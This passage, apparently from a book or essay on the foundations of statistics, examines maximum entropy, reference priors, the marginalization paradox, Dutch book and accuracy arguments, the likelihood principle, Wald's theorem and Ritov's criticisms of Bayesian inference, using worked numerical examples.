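Sometimes a person knows something definite, such as an average. Suppose that a die's many past rolls averaged 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. Countless sets of probabilities have that average. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy selects the one with the largest value of

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₆ log p₆)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally probable, so the principle spreads the probabilities as evenly as the known facts allow. In the solution, each face is more probable than the one before it by a constant factor, which must be about 1.449 to make the average 4.5. The probabilities of faces 1 to 6 are then 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

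Jaynes supported the principle by counting sequences. The vast majority of long sequences of rolls that average 4.5 have frequencies close to these. Rolling 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often also gives an average of 4.5, but in a thousand rolls, the maximum-entropy frequencies can arise in more than 10^90 times as many ways. The die may have other peculiarities, so Jaynes did not claim that it must behave like this. If its frequencies persistently differ from the prediction, the difference is a clue to what the person did not know.

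The maximum entropy principle requires information precise enough to check against a proposed distribution. An average qualifies, but Jaynes's example of "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100" does not. The principle also requires a list of outcomes, and with no other information it reduces to the principle of indifference. For a continuous quantity, entropy is defined only relative to a starting distribution, which must be found by another method, such as a transformation group. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, notes that critics often attack the principle because its results depend on how the problem is represented. He interprets it as a game and distinguishes between ways of applying its results, which he says avoids the difficulty in many cases.

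### Conflict with conditionalization

In 1979 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that maximum entropy can conflict with conditionalization. The loaded die is an example. Suppose someone who has assigned the probabilities above learns that the next roll is even. Conditionalization removes the odd faces and rescales the rest. The person could instead apply maximum entropy again, using both "the roll is even" and "the average is 4.5".

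| Method | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalization on "even" | 0.133 | 0.280 | 0.587 |
| Maximum entropy with "even" and an average of 4.5 | 0.216 | 0.318 | 0.466 |

A good reply to this example is that the average of 4.5 described all the rolls, so keeping it for the even rolls alone misuses the information. Under the original probabilities, the even rolls average 4.9.

A related argument is harder to answer. Conditionalization implies that a person's present credence equals the average of the credences they might have after learning the answer to a question, weighted by how probable they think each answer is. Someone who knows nothing about a die gives each face 1/6, so the probability of "1 or 6" is 1/3. If they then learn that its long-run average is 4.5, maximum entropy raises that probability to 0.40. It also rises to 0.40 if the average is 2.5, and it rises for every average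 except 3.5. A person who plans to use maximum entropy therefore expects to become more confident of "1 or 6", unless they are already certain that the average is 3.5. Abner Shimony proved a general result of this kind in 1973. As a comment under the blog post *Maximum entropy and bayesian updating* (2006) summarises it, the two methods agree only if the constraints had a prior probability of one.

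A defender can use maximum entropy only to set the first prior and leave all later learning to Bayes' theorem. This removes the conflict, but the person must then decide which facts belong in the first prior. Jon Williamson, an objective Bayesian philosopher, prefers to give up conditionalization where the two disagree. In an example from his book, quoted in the online discussion *in defense of objective bayesianism maxent puzzle*, an agent gives probability 0.2 to a Scandinavian called Peterson being a Swede and 0.8 to his being a Norwegian, and then learns that 80 per cent of Scandinavians are Swedes. The agent had given that statistic a probability of 0.2, split evenly between the two nationalities, so conditionalization gives a probability of 0.5 that Peterson is a Swede. Maximum entropy gives 0.8, which Williamson thinks is clearly better. But the fault seems to lie in the agent's prior.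 If the agent had split the 0.2 into 0.16 for a Swede and 0.04 for a Norwegian, as the statistic suggests, conditionalization would also have given 0.8.

### Reference priors

José Bernardo, later joined by Berger, developed the reference prior. To find it, the statistician imagines repeating the experiment without limit and calculates, for each candidate prior, how far the results would be expected to move the posterior away from it. The reference prior is the one for which this expected gain in information is greatest, so in this sense it leaves the most for the data to supply.

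For a single unknown quantity in an ordinary problem, the reference prior is the same as Jeffreys's. With several unknowns, the statistician first names the one of interest, and the two rules can differ. If both the mean and the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution are unknown, Jeffreys's rule gives the prior 1/σ², but the reference prior for the mean is 1/σ. The reference prior leads to the same interval that most statistics courses teach. It also avoids the error in the laboratory problem.

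The best argument for these priors is calibration. Berger describes a medical problem in which doctors estimate three rates from 20 people each: how common a disease is, how often a test detects it, and how often the test is positive in healthy people. They want a 95 per cent interval for the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease. Ideally, the true probability would fall below the interval in 2.5 per cent of studies and above it in another 2.5 per cent. With Jeffreys's prior for each rate, the interval missed on each side between 2.2 and 2.9 per cent of the time in all three cases tried. In one of those cases, a rival method based on log odds missed 0.04 per cent of the time on one side and 4.4 per cent on the other.

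A drawback of the method is that the prior depends on the question. A researcher interested in the mean and another interested in the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation can start from the same information and get different priors. This violates Jaynes's demand, and the priors do not form one coherent set of credences. Berger accepts this and calls coherence by itself "worthless", since always estimating an unknown positive quantity as 17.35426 is perfectly coherent.

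### The marginalization paradox

Many default priors are improper, and in 1972 Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid discovered that improper priors can lead to contradictions. Suppose a machine runs for 10 hours, then 1 hour, then 1 hour between breakdowns. Its original breakdown rate is unknown, but the rate rose tenfold after either the first or the second period. Two analysts start with even odds on these two possibilities.

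The first analyst knows the periods in hours and uses a flat prior for the original rate. The second knows only that the periods were in the ratio 10:1:1. The probabilities of such ratios do not depend on the original rate, so he needs no prior for it. His odds in favour of the earlier change are 3.4 to 1, and hers are 2.4 to 1. Yet her answer also depends only on the ratios, since periods of 100, 10 and 10 hours would give her the same odds. She apparently used no information that he lacked. He cannot remove the discrepancy by changing his starting odds, because its size varies with the data.

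This cannot happen with proper priors. In this example, the 1/s prior for the original rate also makes the two analysts agree, but in more complicated problems a suitable prior may not exist. Jaynes replied to Stone, Dawid and their colleague James Zidek that the two analysts had used different prior information. According to Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, both sides agreed that an improper prior makes sense only as the limit of a sequence of proper ones, and the dispute arose because they had different kinds of limit in mind.

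Wallstrom illustrates this with an example by Stone. A single measurement x has a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for the true value θ is proportional to e^θ. Putting this prior directly into Bayes' theorem gives a posterior centred on x + 1. A proper approximation to it, a normal prior with mean 100 and variance 100, also gives a posterior centred close to x + 1 when x is near 0. But someone with this prior expects x to be near 100, where the posterior is centred almost exactly on x. The usual calculation is therefore accurate only where the data are very unlikely to fall. Wallstrom argues for a limit that is accurate where the data are expected, and shows that it removes the paradox. But such limits seem to exist for few of the problems that had led to inconsistencies, so he concludes that the paradox "remains a serious challenge to objective Bayes".

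### Four recoveries in five

For the treatment that cured four of five patients, indifference, Jeffreys's rule and Jaynes's transformation group give three different default priors.

| Prior | Estimated recovery rate after 4 of 5 | Probability that the rate is above one half | Estimated recovery rate after 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2,1/2) | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
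| Haldane, Beta(0,0) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1 (improper) |

These differences are smaller than those between the opinion-based priors in the previous section, which gave estimated recovery rates from 0.40 to 0.71 after four of five patients recovered. After 400 recoveries in 500 patients, all three estimates round to 0.80. The rules therefore reduce disagreement considerably but do not remove it when data are few. If all five patients recover, the estimated chance that the next one will not is 14 per cent, 8 per cent or zero, depending on the rule. This difference could matter a great deal if the condition is fatal.

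Past frequencies can help with the choice of prior. Berger reports that in 1925 Egon Pearson collected many proportions from different experiments and estimated the prior they might have come from, which was close to Jeffreys's. But this is evidence about the kinds of proportion researchers happened to study, so a doctor would need to consider whether her treatment is like them.

### Counting truth assignments

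Van Horn's 2017 theorem, which yields particular probabilities as well as the rules for combining them, has four requirements:

- Logically equivalent statements are interchangeable.
- Defining a new symbol as an abbreviation changes no plausibility that does not involve it.
- Adding irrelevant information changes nothing.
- If A implies B but B does not imply A, then B is strictly more plausible than A.

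The requirements include nothing about real numbers, denials or continuity, so Halpern's and Shafer's objections to Cox's assumptions do not apply to them. They imply that the probability of A given a premise X must be the number of ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the basic statements that make both A and X true, divided by the number that make X true.

Van Horn applies this to another puzzle by Bertrand. One box has a gold coin in each of its two drawers, another has two silver coins, and a third has one of each. Somebody opens a drawer of the middle box and finds gold. The probability that its other drawer also holds gold is 2/3, though the box might seem equally likely to be the gold one or the mixed one. Six arrangements of the coins in the three boxes fit what we know, and the other drawer of the middle box holds gold in four of them. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer.

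The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who spent years looking for the right numerical measure of evidence, had already rejected this way of counting. If the premise mentions a thousand patients and puts no restriction on who recovers, every pattern of recoveries counts once. After 999 recoveries, the last patient recovers in one of the two remaining patterns, so the probability is still 1/2. Carnap complained that this amounted to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". This way of counting gives the same fair-coin prior that Davis used for the sex of priests.

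Van Horn replies that Carnap had left background information out of the premise. People who learn from experience believe that the patients have something in common, such as a shared recovery rate, and the premise should include this as a hidden variable. Suppose the rate is 0, 1/2 or 1, and each patient is in one of two hidden states. A patient recovers in neither state if the rate is 0, in one if it is 1/2, and in both if it is 1. For two patients there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. The first patient recovers in six of them, and both patients recover in five. The probability that the second recovers is therefore 1/2 at first, and it rises to 5/6 once the first has recovered. As the number of possible rates grows, this probability approaches the one given by a flat prior on the rate.

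This answers Carnap's complaint, but it largely moves the choice of prior into the premise. Van Horn shows how to write any continuous prior for a success rate as such a premise. The sceptic about the new drug could get his 0.01 by stating that exactly one of a hundred cases holds and that the drug works only in the first, while the optimist could get 0.5 by stating nothing about the drug. Both would count the cases correctly, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either premise.

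This can happen even with premises that everybody accepts, as in the Sirius question. If the premise contains nothing about life, the probability of life is 1/2. If we add that life needs planets, the count gives 1/3, and if we also add that life needs water, it gives 1/5. A person who has always known these facts has to decide which of them to write down. Van Horn would say that they all belong in the premise, but the list of things that life needs is very long, and each addition makes life less probable.

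Stating background knowledge as a premise still helps, because other people can examine and dispute explicit statements. Van Horn leaves open whether all background knowledge can be stated this way. A vague impression that most new drugs fail, for instance, does not obviously translate into a set of a hundred cases.

### Does evidence fix one credence?

Philosophers debate whether the aim of all these rules is attainable. Jaynes's demand expresses the uniqueness thesis, that a body of evidence justifies only one credence in any given proposition. Permissivists, including subjective Bayesians, hold that it can justify several.

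In an influential 2005 article, Roger White argued against permissivism by asking why anyone should trust a belief that the evidence does not require. Suppose the evidence about the drug permits credences of both 0.5 and 0.01. A colleague could then take a pill that gave him one of the two at random, and his credence would be as well justified as if he had reached it by careful thought. White found this absurd. Permissivists answer that people have different standards for weighing evidence, for instance because some care more about finding truths and others more about avoiding errors. The optimist trusts her own standards more than a random pill, so her credence is not arbitrary from her point of view. But as a permissivist she also admits that the sceptic's standards are reasonable, and she must explain why she does not move towards them.

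The disagreement among the known rules does not settle whether there is a single right credence. There may be one that nobody has found a way to calculate, but it would not help the two colleagues, because each could claim to have found it.

A recent paper, *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, tries to supply the missing method. It holds that equal probabilities are always correct once somebody has specified every indivisible possibility. Standard probability theory does not allow a uniform distribution over infinitely many separate cases, so the paper uses infinitesimal numbers, infinitely many of which can add up to 1. This gives every fully specified statement one definite probability. The paper acknowledges, however, that specifying the possibilities is the main difficulty, and that dividing them into a claim and its denial gives any claim a probability of 1/2, including the claim that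 the sun will rise tomorrow. It leaves the derivation of the 1/s prior from equal probabilities to future work. The problem of the cube therefore remains, as the question of what the indivisible possibilities are.

Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, start from the requirement that equivalent statements of a problem get the same answer. Jos Uffink showed in 1995 that an earlier set of axioms for maximum entropy also allowed a family of rival formulas, and an additional condition in their axioms rules out the rivals. If renaming the parts of a problem must also make no difference, the starting distribution has to be uniform, but one still has to decide what the parts are. Their example is a building with four rooms on the first floor, three on the second and two on the third. The probability that a person is on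 the first floor is 4/9 if all rooms are equally probable and 1/3 if all floors are.

Liu draws the opposite lesson from the failures of formal rules. He values Jeffreys's, maximum-entropy and reference priors as mathematical tools, but argues that nobody should call them objective representations of ignorance. Their good results, such as the standard interval for a normal mean, come from calibration, which a researcher has to check separately for each use. He writes that "if one wants to do Bayes, one should be genuinely Bayesian", meaning that the prior should express real scientific knowledge, personal judgement or earlier data. When no such prior is available, he recommends a method without priors that reports separately how far the data support a claim and how far they fail to rule it out.

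## Whether abandoning Bayes leads to inconsistency

Liu's advice to work without a prior when no genuine one is available conflicts with an old claim that people who depart from Bayesian reasoning contradict themselves or expose themselves to sure losses. The claim covers three departures: holding credences that break the rules of probability, changing coherent credences by some rule other than conditionalization, and analysing data without assigning a probability to the unknown quantity. The claim is strongest against incoherent credences and weakest against statistics without priors.

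### Credences that break the rules

*Truth and Probability* (Ramsey, 1926) derived the rules of probability from betting, twenty years before Richard Cox derived them from consistency. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in A and also 0.6 in not-A. They should consider 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and also for a ticket that pays 1 if A is false. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person loses 0.20 whatever happens. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy the two tickets from the person for 0.80 and collect 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

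The betting argument for the product rule needs a conditional bet, which is called off and the stake refunded if a stated condition fails. Ramsey used such bets to define a person's credence in H given E. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.6 in H given E, but 0.4 in "E and H", where the product rule requires 0.3. The bookmaker sells them a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if "E and H" is true, buys from them for 0.60 a ticket that pays 1 if H is true, conditional on E, and sells them a ticket for 0.30 that pays 0.60 if E is false. The person loses 0.10 on these trades, and all later payments cancel out, whichever of the statements are true.

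Ramsey wrote that anyone who broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning better". Bruno de Finetti proved the exact result in the 1930s. Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, a book on mathematical finance and machine learning, states it for a person who names prices at which they would take either side of various bets. Some combination of those bets guarantees them a loss exactly when the prices cannot be extended to a full set of probabilities. One direction follows because, if the prices come from probabilities, every bet has an average gain of zero. Every combination of bets then also averages zero, so it cannot lose in every case. Albanese points out that the same theorem is fundamental to finance, where it means that a market offers no riskless profit exactly when some set of probabilities makes every price fair.

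An obvious objection is that people can refuse to bet. Ramsey knew that bets for money measure belief badly, because some people love or hate gambling and an extra pound matters less to the rich. He therefore defined credences in terms of preferences between outcomes of any kind, and remarked that anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. The loss of money is only a symptom of inconsistency. The two tickets on A and not-A are together worth exactly 1, so a person who would pay 1.20 for them one at a time puts two different values on the same thing. Their choices would then depend on how the offer was worded, which Ramsey called absurd.

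The philosopher James Joyce removed betting from the argument in 1998. He scored credences by their distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. If the penalty is the square of the distance, the person with 0.6 in both A and not-A gets a penalty of 0.16 for whichever statement is true and 0.36 for the other, a total of 0.52. Moving both credences to 0.5 would reduce the total to 0.50 whether A is true or false, so the person could get closer to the truth without learning anything. Joyce proved that incoherent credences have this defect under a wide class of penalties.

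The result depends on the penalty. If the penalty is the plain distance, both pairs of credences score 1 and the advantage disappears. Defenders reject plain distance because it rewards exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.6 would expect the smallest penalty from announcing 1. This is a good reason, although the calculation behind it already treats the credence as a probability.

Both arguments also assume that each belief corresponds to a single number. Someone might pay at most 0.40 for a ticket on A, sell one for no less than 0.60, and have the same two prices for not-A. A bookmaker cannot guarantee this person a loss, yet the person has no single credence in A or in not-A. The next section takes up this possibility. The arguments still apply to anyone who does put a single number on each belief, which includes most people who report probabilities. So David Cox (1978), in *Foundations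 of Statistical Inference*, went too far in thinking that the arguments for coherence collapse once somebody admits that there are different kinds of uncertainty.

### Changing credences by another rule

Ramsey also stated the rule now called conditionalization, but he had no betting argument for it. He warned that a person's credence in H given E may differ from the credence in H that the person would have after learning E, because learning E might, for psychological reasons, "profoundly alter his whole system of beliefs".

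David Lewis devised the missing bet, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.6 in H given E, but plans to lower their credence in H to 0.4 on learning E. Before anyone knows whether E is true, the bookmaker sells them a conditional ticket on H for 0.60 and, for 0.10, a ticket that pays 0.20 if E is true. Both prices are fair by the person's credences. If E turns out to be true, the bookmaker offers to buy back the ticket on H for 0.40, a price the person will then think fair.

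| The person's payments and receipts | If E is false | If E is true |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional ticket on H | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Buys the ticket on E | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Gets a refund on the conditional ticket | +0.60 | 0 |
| Collects on the ticket on E | 0 | +0.20 |
| Sells back the ticket on H | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The bookmaker makes 0.10 either way and doesn't need to know more about E or H than the person does. If the person planned to move above 0.6, the bookmaker would take the other side of every bet, so only a plan to move to exactly 0.6 avoids a sure loss.

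The bookmaker has to know the plan. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, replied that this strategy does not work against a person with no fixed plan. If the bookmaker makes the bets in the table and the person moves to 0.8 instead of 0.4, the bookmaker has to pay 0.80 for the ticket on H and loses 0.30. Van Fraassen concluded that anyone who adopts a rule for responding to evidence should adopt conditionalization, but that rationality does not require anyone to adopt a rule. The optimist about the new drug, who sees a recovery and suddenly switches from her own 0.91 to the sceptic's 0.09, may therefore be safe from Lewis's bookmaker, though her change of mind might still be foolish.

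The philosopher David Christensen questioned whether a sure loss spread over time shows a fault. Before the recovery, a bookmaker could sell the optimist a ticket on the drug for 0.50 and buy the same ticket from the sceptic for 0.01, making 0.49 whatever the drug does. But we don't call two colleagues irrational as a pair because they disagree. A critic can likewise say that one person whose beliefs differ between Monday and Friday is not thereby irrational, unless there is some further reason why the Friday beliefs should follow from the Monday ones.

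Hilary Greaves and David Wallace offered such a reason in 2006, based on accuracy. Before learning whether E is true, the person can work out how well each plan would do. With the squared penalty, the expected penalty for moving to x on learning E is

0.6 × (1 − x)² + 0.4 × x²

The expected penalty is 0.28 for the plan to move to 0.4 and 0.24 for the plan to move to 0.6, which is the lowest of any plan. Greaves and Wallace proved that conditionalization always has the best expected accuracy, provided that the penalty never leads a person to expect some other credence to beat their own. A person who plans to break the rule therefore expects to do worse than by following it. The argument has less force against someone who has already moved to 0.4, because by their new credence 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.24 and 0.6 has one of 0.28.

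Sometimes a person ought to break the rule of conditionalization. David Cox noted that data may show features nobody had expected, and that it can then be right to reassess one's other information. In such cases, he wrote, inconsistency over time is "positively to be encouraged". For example, observers who had left the strictly alternating coin out of their priors could never learn its pattern by updating. The betting and accuracy arguments apply to the possibilities a person has thought of, and conditionalization is the right plan for those.

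### Why the stopping plan matters

Many statisticians never assign credences to the quantities they study, so Dutch book arguments do not apply to them. Critics instead object that these statisticians' methods treat identical evidence differently.

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads. To test whether the coin is fair, a frequentist calculates a p-value, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this extreme. If the researcher had planned 12 tosses, the extreme results are 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads, with a total probability of 299/4096, or 0.073. If the researcher had planned to toss until the third tail, the extreme results are those that take at least 12 tosses. This happens when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails, which has a probability of 67/2048, or 0.033. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the same tosses are significant evidence against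 fairness under the second plan but not the first.

If the coin's chance of heads is θ, the likelihood is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the plan for 12 tosses and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the plan to stop at the third tail. The factors 220 and 55 count the possible orders of the tosses and don't depend on θ, so they cancel in Bayes' theorem. A Bayesian with a flat prior therefore gives a probability of 0.95 that the coin favours heads for either plan. According to the likelihood principle, results with proportional likelihoods should support the same conclusion. A Bayesian follows this principle if the prior is the same under both plans, but Jeffreys's rule can give a different prior for each.

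To supporters of the principle, it seems odd that the researcher's private intentions should affect what we can infer about the coin from the tosses. Frequentists answer that the plan determines how often a method misleads. David Cox gives an example in which the plan matters more. An experimenter takes measurements until their average lies four standard errors from zero. Even if the true value is zero, this will eventually happen with probability 1, though it may take an astronomically long time. Under the likelihood principle, the result counts the same as if the experimenter had fixed the number of measurements in advance. Cox suggests that this might be enough to refute the principle.

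An experimenter who keeps measuring until the average is four standard errors from zero can mislead a Bayesian, but how badly depends on the prior. Suppose the Bayesian gives even odds that the true value is exactly zero and otherwise uses a normal prior whose standard deviation equals the error of a single measurement. If the experimenter needed a billion measurements to reach four standard errors, the Bayes factor is about 11 to 1 in favour of zero. When the true value is zero, the chance that the Bayes factor against it will ever reach 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, whatever the stopping plan. A flat prior sets no such limit. At four standard errors, it gives a probability above 0.9999 that the true value has the same sign as the average, and the experimenter is certain to reach that point eventually even when the true value is zero.

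Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, raises a practical objection to Bayesian methods. Some statisticians recommended them after psychologists failed to replicate many published findings. One cause of those failures was that researchers kept collecting data until they reached significance. Ritov finds it surprising to address this problem with a method that deliberately ignores when the researcher stopped.

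### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum published a proof that the likelihood principle follows from two ideas that frequentists generally accept, sufficiency and conditionality. Under sufficiency, if a summary of the data keeps everything that bears on the unknown quantity, two results with the same summary support the same conclusion. Under conditionality, if somebody draws lots to decide which of two experiments to run, only the experiment they run matters.

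If the researcher draws lots to choose between tossing 12 times and tossing until the third tail, 9 heads in 12 tosses could come from either plan. The two possible results have proportional likelihoods, so a sufficient summary need not record which plan was used, and by sufficiency both results support the same conclusion. By conditionality, each result supports the conclusion it would have supported if nobody had drawn lots. Even without the lots, then, 9 heads in 12 tosses must support the same conclusion under either plan, as the likelihood principle requires.

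Frequentists have attacked both steps. As David Cox reports, John Kalbfleisch argued that the larger experiment is an artefact and that sufficiency should apply only to experiments that somebody physically performs. James Durbin argued that the sufficient summary leaves out which plan the researcher followed, so nobody who relies on it may then condition on the plan. Cox thought Kalbfleisch's objection was more important.

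Deborah Mayo argued in 2014 that the proof uses its two premises in incompatible ways. A frequentist who treats the two results as one result of the larger experiment has to average over the draw, which gives a p-value of (0.073 + 0.033)/2, or 0.053. Under conditionality, the same frequentist must not average and must report 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan. On Mayo's account, no single analysis can do both, so a frequentist can respect sufficiency and conditionality and still reject the likelihood principle. In 2015 the philosopher Greg Gandenberger published a new proof designed to avoid such objections, and the dispute continues.

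Even a frequentist who accepted the likelihood principle would not have to adopt priors. Some statisticians obey the principle by reporting only the likelihood. Cox recommends this for comparing two exactly stated values but finds it of limited use beyond that, because a likelihood over many unknowns is hard to present or interpret and its peak can be far from the true values.

### A procedure that is right 75 per cent of the time

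A long-run guarantee can also mislead about a particular case. In a well-known example from Berger and Robert Wolpert's 1988 book on the likelihood principle, an instrument gives two independent readings of an unknown number, each equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. The analyst reports the midpoint if the readings differ, and the reading minus one if they agree.

The readings differ half the time, and the report is then certain to be right, because readings of 4 and 6 can only come from 5. When they agree, the report is right half the time, because readings of 6 and 6 can come from 5 or 7. The procedure is therefore right 75 per cent of the time, whatever the true number is, which makes it a 75 per cent confidence procedure by the usual definition.

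Announcing 75 per cent confidence would be strange after readings of 4 and 6, when the answer is certain, or after 6 and 6, when the procedure is right only half the time. An analyst who treated 0.75 as a fair betting price in every case would also lose money. An opponent could buy tickets on the report when the readings differ and sell them when the readings agree, gaining 0.25 a round on average. This is not a Dutch book, because the analyst may win a given round. Cox nevertheless calls the existence of such recognisable cases worrying.

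Frequentists have a good answer to this example. They can calculate the error rate separately for pairs that differ and pairs that agree, and report 100 per cent or 50 per cent confidence accordingly. Cox regards it as crucial that the imagined repetitions resemble the case at hand, as Fisher repeatedly urged. But Cox adds that nobody had yet found a satisfactory general rule for choosing which features of the data to hold fixed. Frequentists therefore have a problem much like the Bayesian problem of choosing a prior.

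Unlike the Bayesian answer, the frequentist guarantee of 50 per cent for readings of 6 and 6 also holds whether the number is 5 or 7. A Bayesian whose prior odds favour 5 over 7 by nine to one will give 5 a probability of 0.9 every time the readings are 6 and 6, even if the number is 7. Cox asks how anyone would feel about a method that gave a misleading answer most of the time under some plausible set of repetitions. A medicines regulator has good reason to care about this, because it judges many drugs and answers to people with different priors, and coherence does not limit how often it will be wrong.

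### What Wald's theorem proves

In the 1940s Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, proved a theorem that connects a modest frequentist standard, admissibility, to Bayesian procedures. A procedure is inadmissible if another has an average loss that is no higher whatever the truth is, and lower for at least one possible truth. Under broad conditions, every admissible procedure is the best one for some prior, or a limit of such procedures.

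In the drug example, with its recovery rates of 0.5 and 0.05, a hospital treats one patient and must decide whether to buy the drug. It loses 1 if it buys a useless drug or rejects one that works.

| Hospital's rule | Average loss if the drug works | Average loss if it does nothing | Best if the prior that it works is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy | 0 | 1 | above 0.66 |
| Buy if the patient recovers | 0.5 | 0.05 | between 0.09 and 0.66 |
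| Never buy | 1 | 0 | below 0.09 |
| Buy if the patient does not recover | 0.5 | 0.95 | no value |

Buying only if the patient fails to recover is inadmissible, because buying only after a recovery does as well if the drug works and better if it doesn't. The other three rules are admissible, and each is best for some range of priors. In the general proof, each rule is a point whose two coordinates are its average losses under the two hypotheses. Choosing between two rules at random gives a point on the straight line between them, so all the possible rules together fill a convex region. The admissible rules lie along its lower left edge, and a straight line through each of them touches the region without cutting it. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the prior probabilities for which the rule is best.

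The theorem does not tell the hospital which prior to use. The optimist, at 0.5, would buy after a recovery, and the sceptic, at 0.01, would never buy. Both rules are admissible, and so is buying whatever happens to the patient, so admissibility excludes waste but allows a procedure that ignores the data. The prior in the theorem is only a set of weights that somebody can calculate from a procedure after choosing it, and nobody has to believe it. George Barnard, a British statistician, concluded from Wald's work that people who disbelieve in priors should still behave as if they had one. A frequentist can accept this and go on choosing procedures by their error rates.

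### Honest priors and very many unknowns

Ritov accepts Wald's theorem but denies that it supports subjective Bayesians. He distinguishes people whose priors represent their real beliefs from people who use any prior that gives a good procedure. The prior in Wald's proof depends on the losses and on the procedure, and Ritov argues that in general it cannot represent anyone's view of the world. He thinks the theorem shows only that someone with software limited to Bayesian procedures can still use it for most problems.

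Ritov says much the same about Savage, who proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain postulates acts as if they were weighting the possible states of the world by probabilities. Ritov replies that the proof doesn't show these weights are beliefs. He adds that the postulates, applied after the data are in, don't require any relation between what a person does after one result and what they would have done after another. The arguments for conditionalization try to supply that relation.

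His main argument concerns modern problems with more unknown quantities than observations. Suppose there are 10,000 unknown effects, each somewhere between −1 and 1, and a statistician knows nothing that relates them. An obvious prior treats them as independent and uniformly distributed over that range. Under this prior, the probability that the average of the first 5,000 effects differs from the average of the rest by more than 0.05 is less than 1 in 10,000. The statistician chose the prior to express ignorance, but it implies near-certainty about something they had never considered.

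Tiny differences between priors also matter when there are many unknowns. Suppose one prior gives each unknown an independent normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and another centres it on 0.002. Nobody has beliefs precise enough to choose between them. With four million unknowns, however, the first prior gives a probability of 0.98 that their average is below 0.001, and the second gives the same probability that it is above 0.001. Because almost identical priors can make almost entirely different possibilities likely, Ritov finds little reassurance in guarantees like Doob's, which cover only the possibilities that are likely under the prior.

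An example he developed with James Robins shows the practical effect. Researchers want to know what share of a population has some condition. Each person has an unknown chance of having it and a chance of answering the survey that the researchers know exactly. Suppose half of the people answer with probability 0.9 and have the condition with probability 0.6, while the other half answer with probability 0.1 and have it with probability 0.4. The true share is 0.5, but the share among those who answer is about 0.58, however large the survey. A frequentist corrects this by weighting each answer by one divided by that person's chance of answering, which gives 0.5 on average.

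The known chances of answering enter the likelihood only as constant factors, so they cancel in Bayes' theorem, as the stopping plan does. They can affect the Bayesian's answer only through the prior. In this simplified version, a Bayesian could easily allow the two halves to have different rates. In Ritov's version, everybody's chances may differ, and the statistician sees no reason to connect illness with answering. A prior that reflects this belief treats the two as unrelated, and the estimate comes close to the plain average of the answers. That estimate varies slightly less from survey to survey than the frequentist's, but it fails badly if the two are correlated after all. Bayesians have found priors that reproduce the weighted estimate, but Ritov objects that these priors come from studying the frequentist method and contradict what their users say they believe.

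A subjective Bayesian can reply that someone who guards against a correlation must think it possible, and should include it in the prior. This is a fair reply for the survey, which has one obvious correlation to worry about, but it is harder to extend to thousands of unknowns, which can be related in more ways than anyone could list. Ritov also proves that, for a class of rough curves, a Bayesian who chooses a prior without regard to the question cannot estimate certain totals, such as the area under the square of the curve, as fast as a frequentist can. A Bayesian can match the frequentist only by using different priors for different questions about the same curve. Like reference priors, these do not form one coherent set of credences.

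Bayesian calculation can still be useful, and Ritov says that good Bayesian procedures exist for most of his examples. But in these problems a statistician who insists on coherent, sincere credences gets worse answers than one who does not, which reverses the usual charge against abandoning Bayes.

### Is Bayes' rule itself inconsistent?

In geophysics, Mosegaard and Curtis (2024) make a more drastic charge in *Inconsistency and Acausality in Bayesian Inference for Physical Problems*. They argue that Bayes' theorem is inadmissible for continuous quantities because the answer can depend on the units used to describe the problem. They rely on the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which concerns conditions that have zero probability.

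One of their examples involves waves crossing two blocks of material. Suppose the data leave all pairs of speeds between 1 and 2 equally probable, and the scientist then adds the assumption that the two speeds are exactly equal. If the scientist works with speeds, the common speed has a probability of 0.5 of being below 1.5. If the scientist works with slowness, which is one divided by speed, the same steps give 0.34. The answers differ because exact equality has a probability of zero, so the scientist has to approach it through near-equality, and pairs with nearly equal speeds are not the same set as pairs with nearly equal slownesses. The second set contains more of the fast pairs.

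Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) reply in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms of Bayesian inference* that Bayes' rule does not do this. Bayesians condition on the value of a measured variable, and their model gives a probability for every range of values the variable could take. This determines which outcomes count as close to the observed one. If a scientist re-expresses the data in other units, the likelihood changes by a factor that depends only on the data, and that factor cancels in Bayes' rule. The equality of the two speeds was not a measurement. A scientist who thinks the blocks have the same speed should start with one unknown speed and a prior for it. One who thinks they might have the same speed can give that possibility a positive probability from the start.

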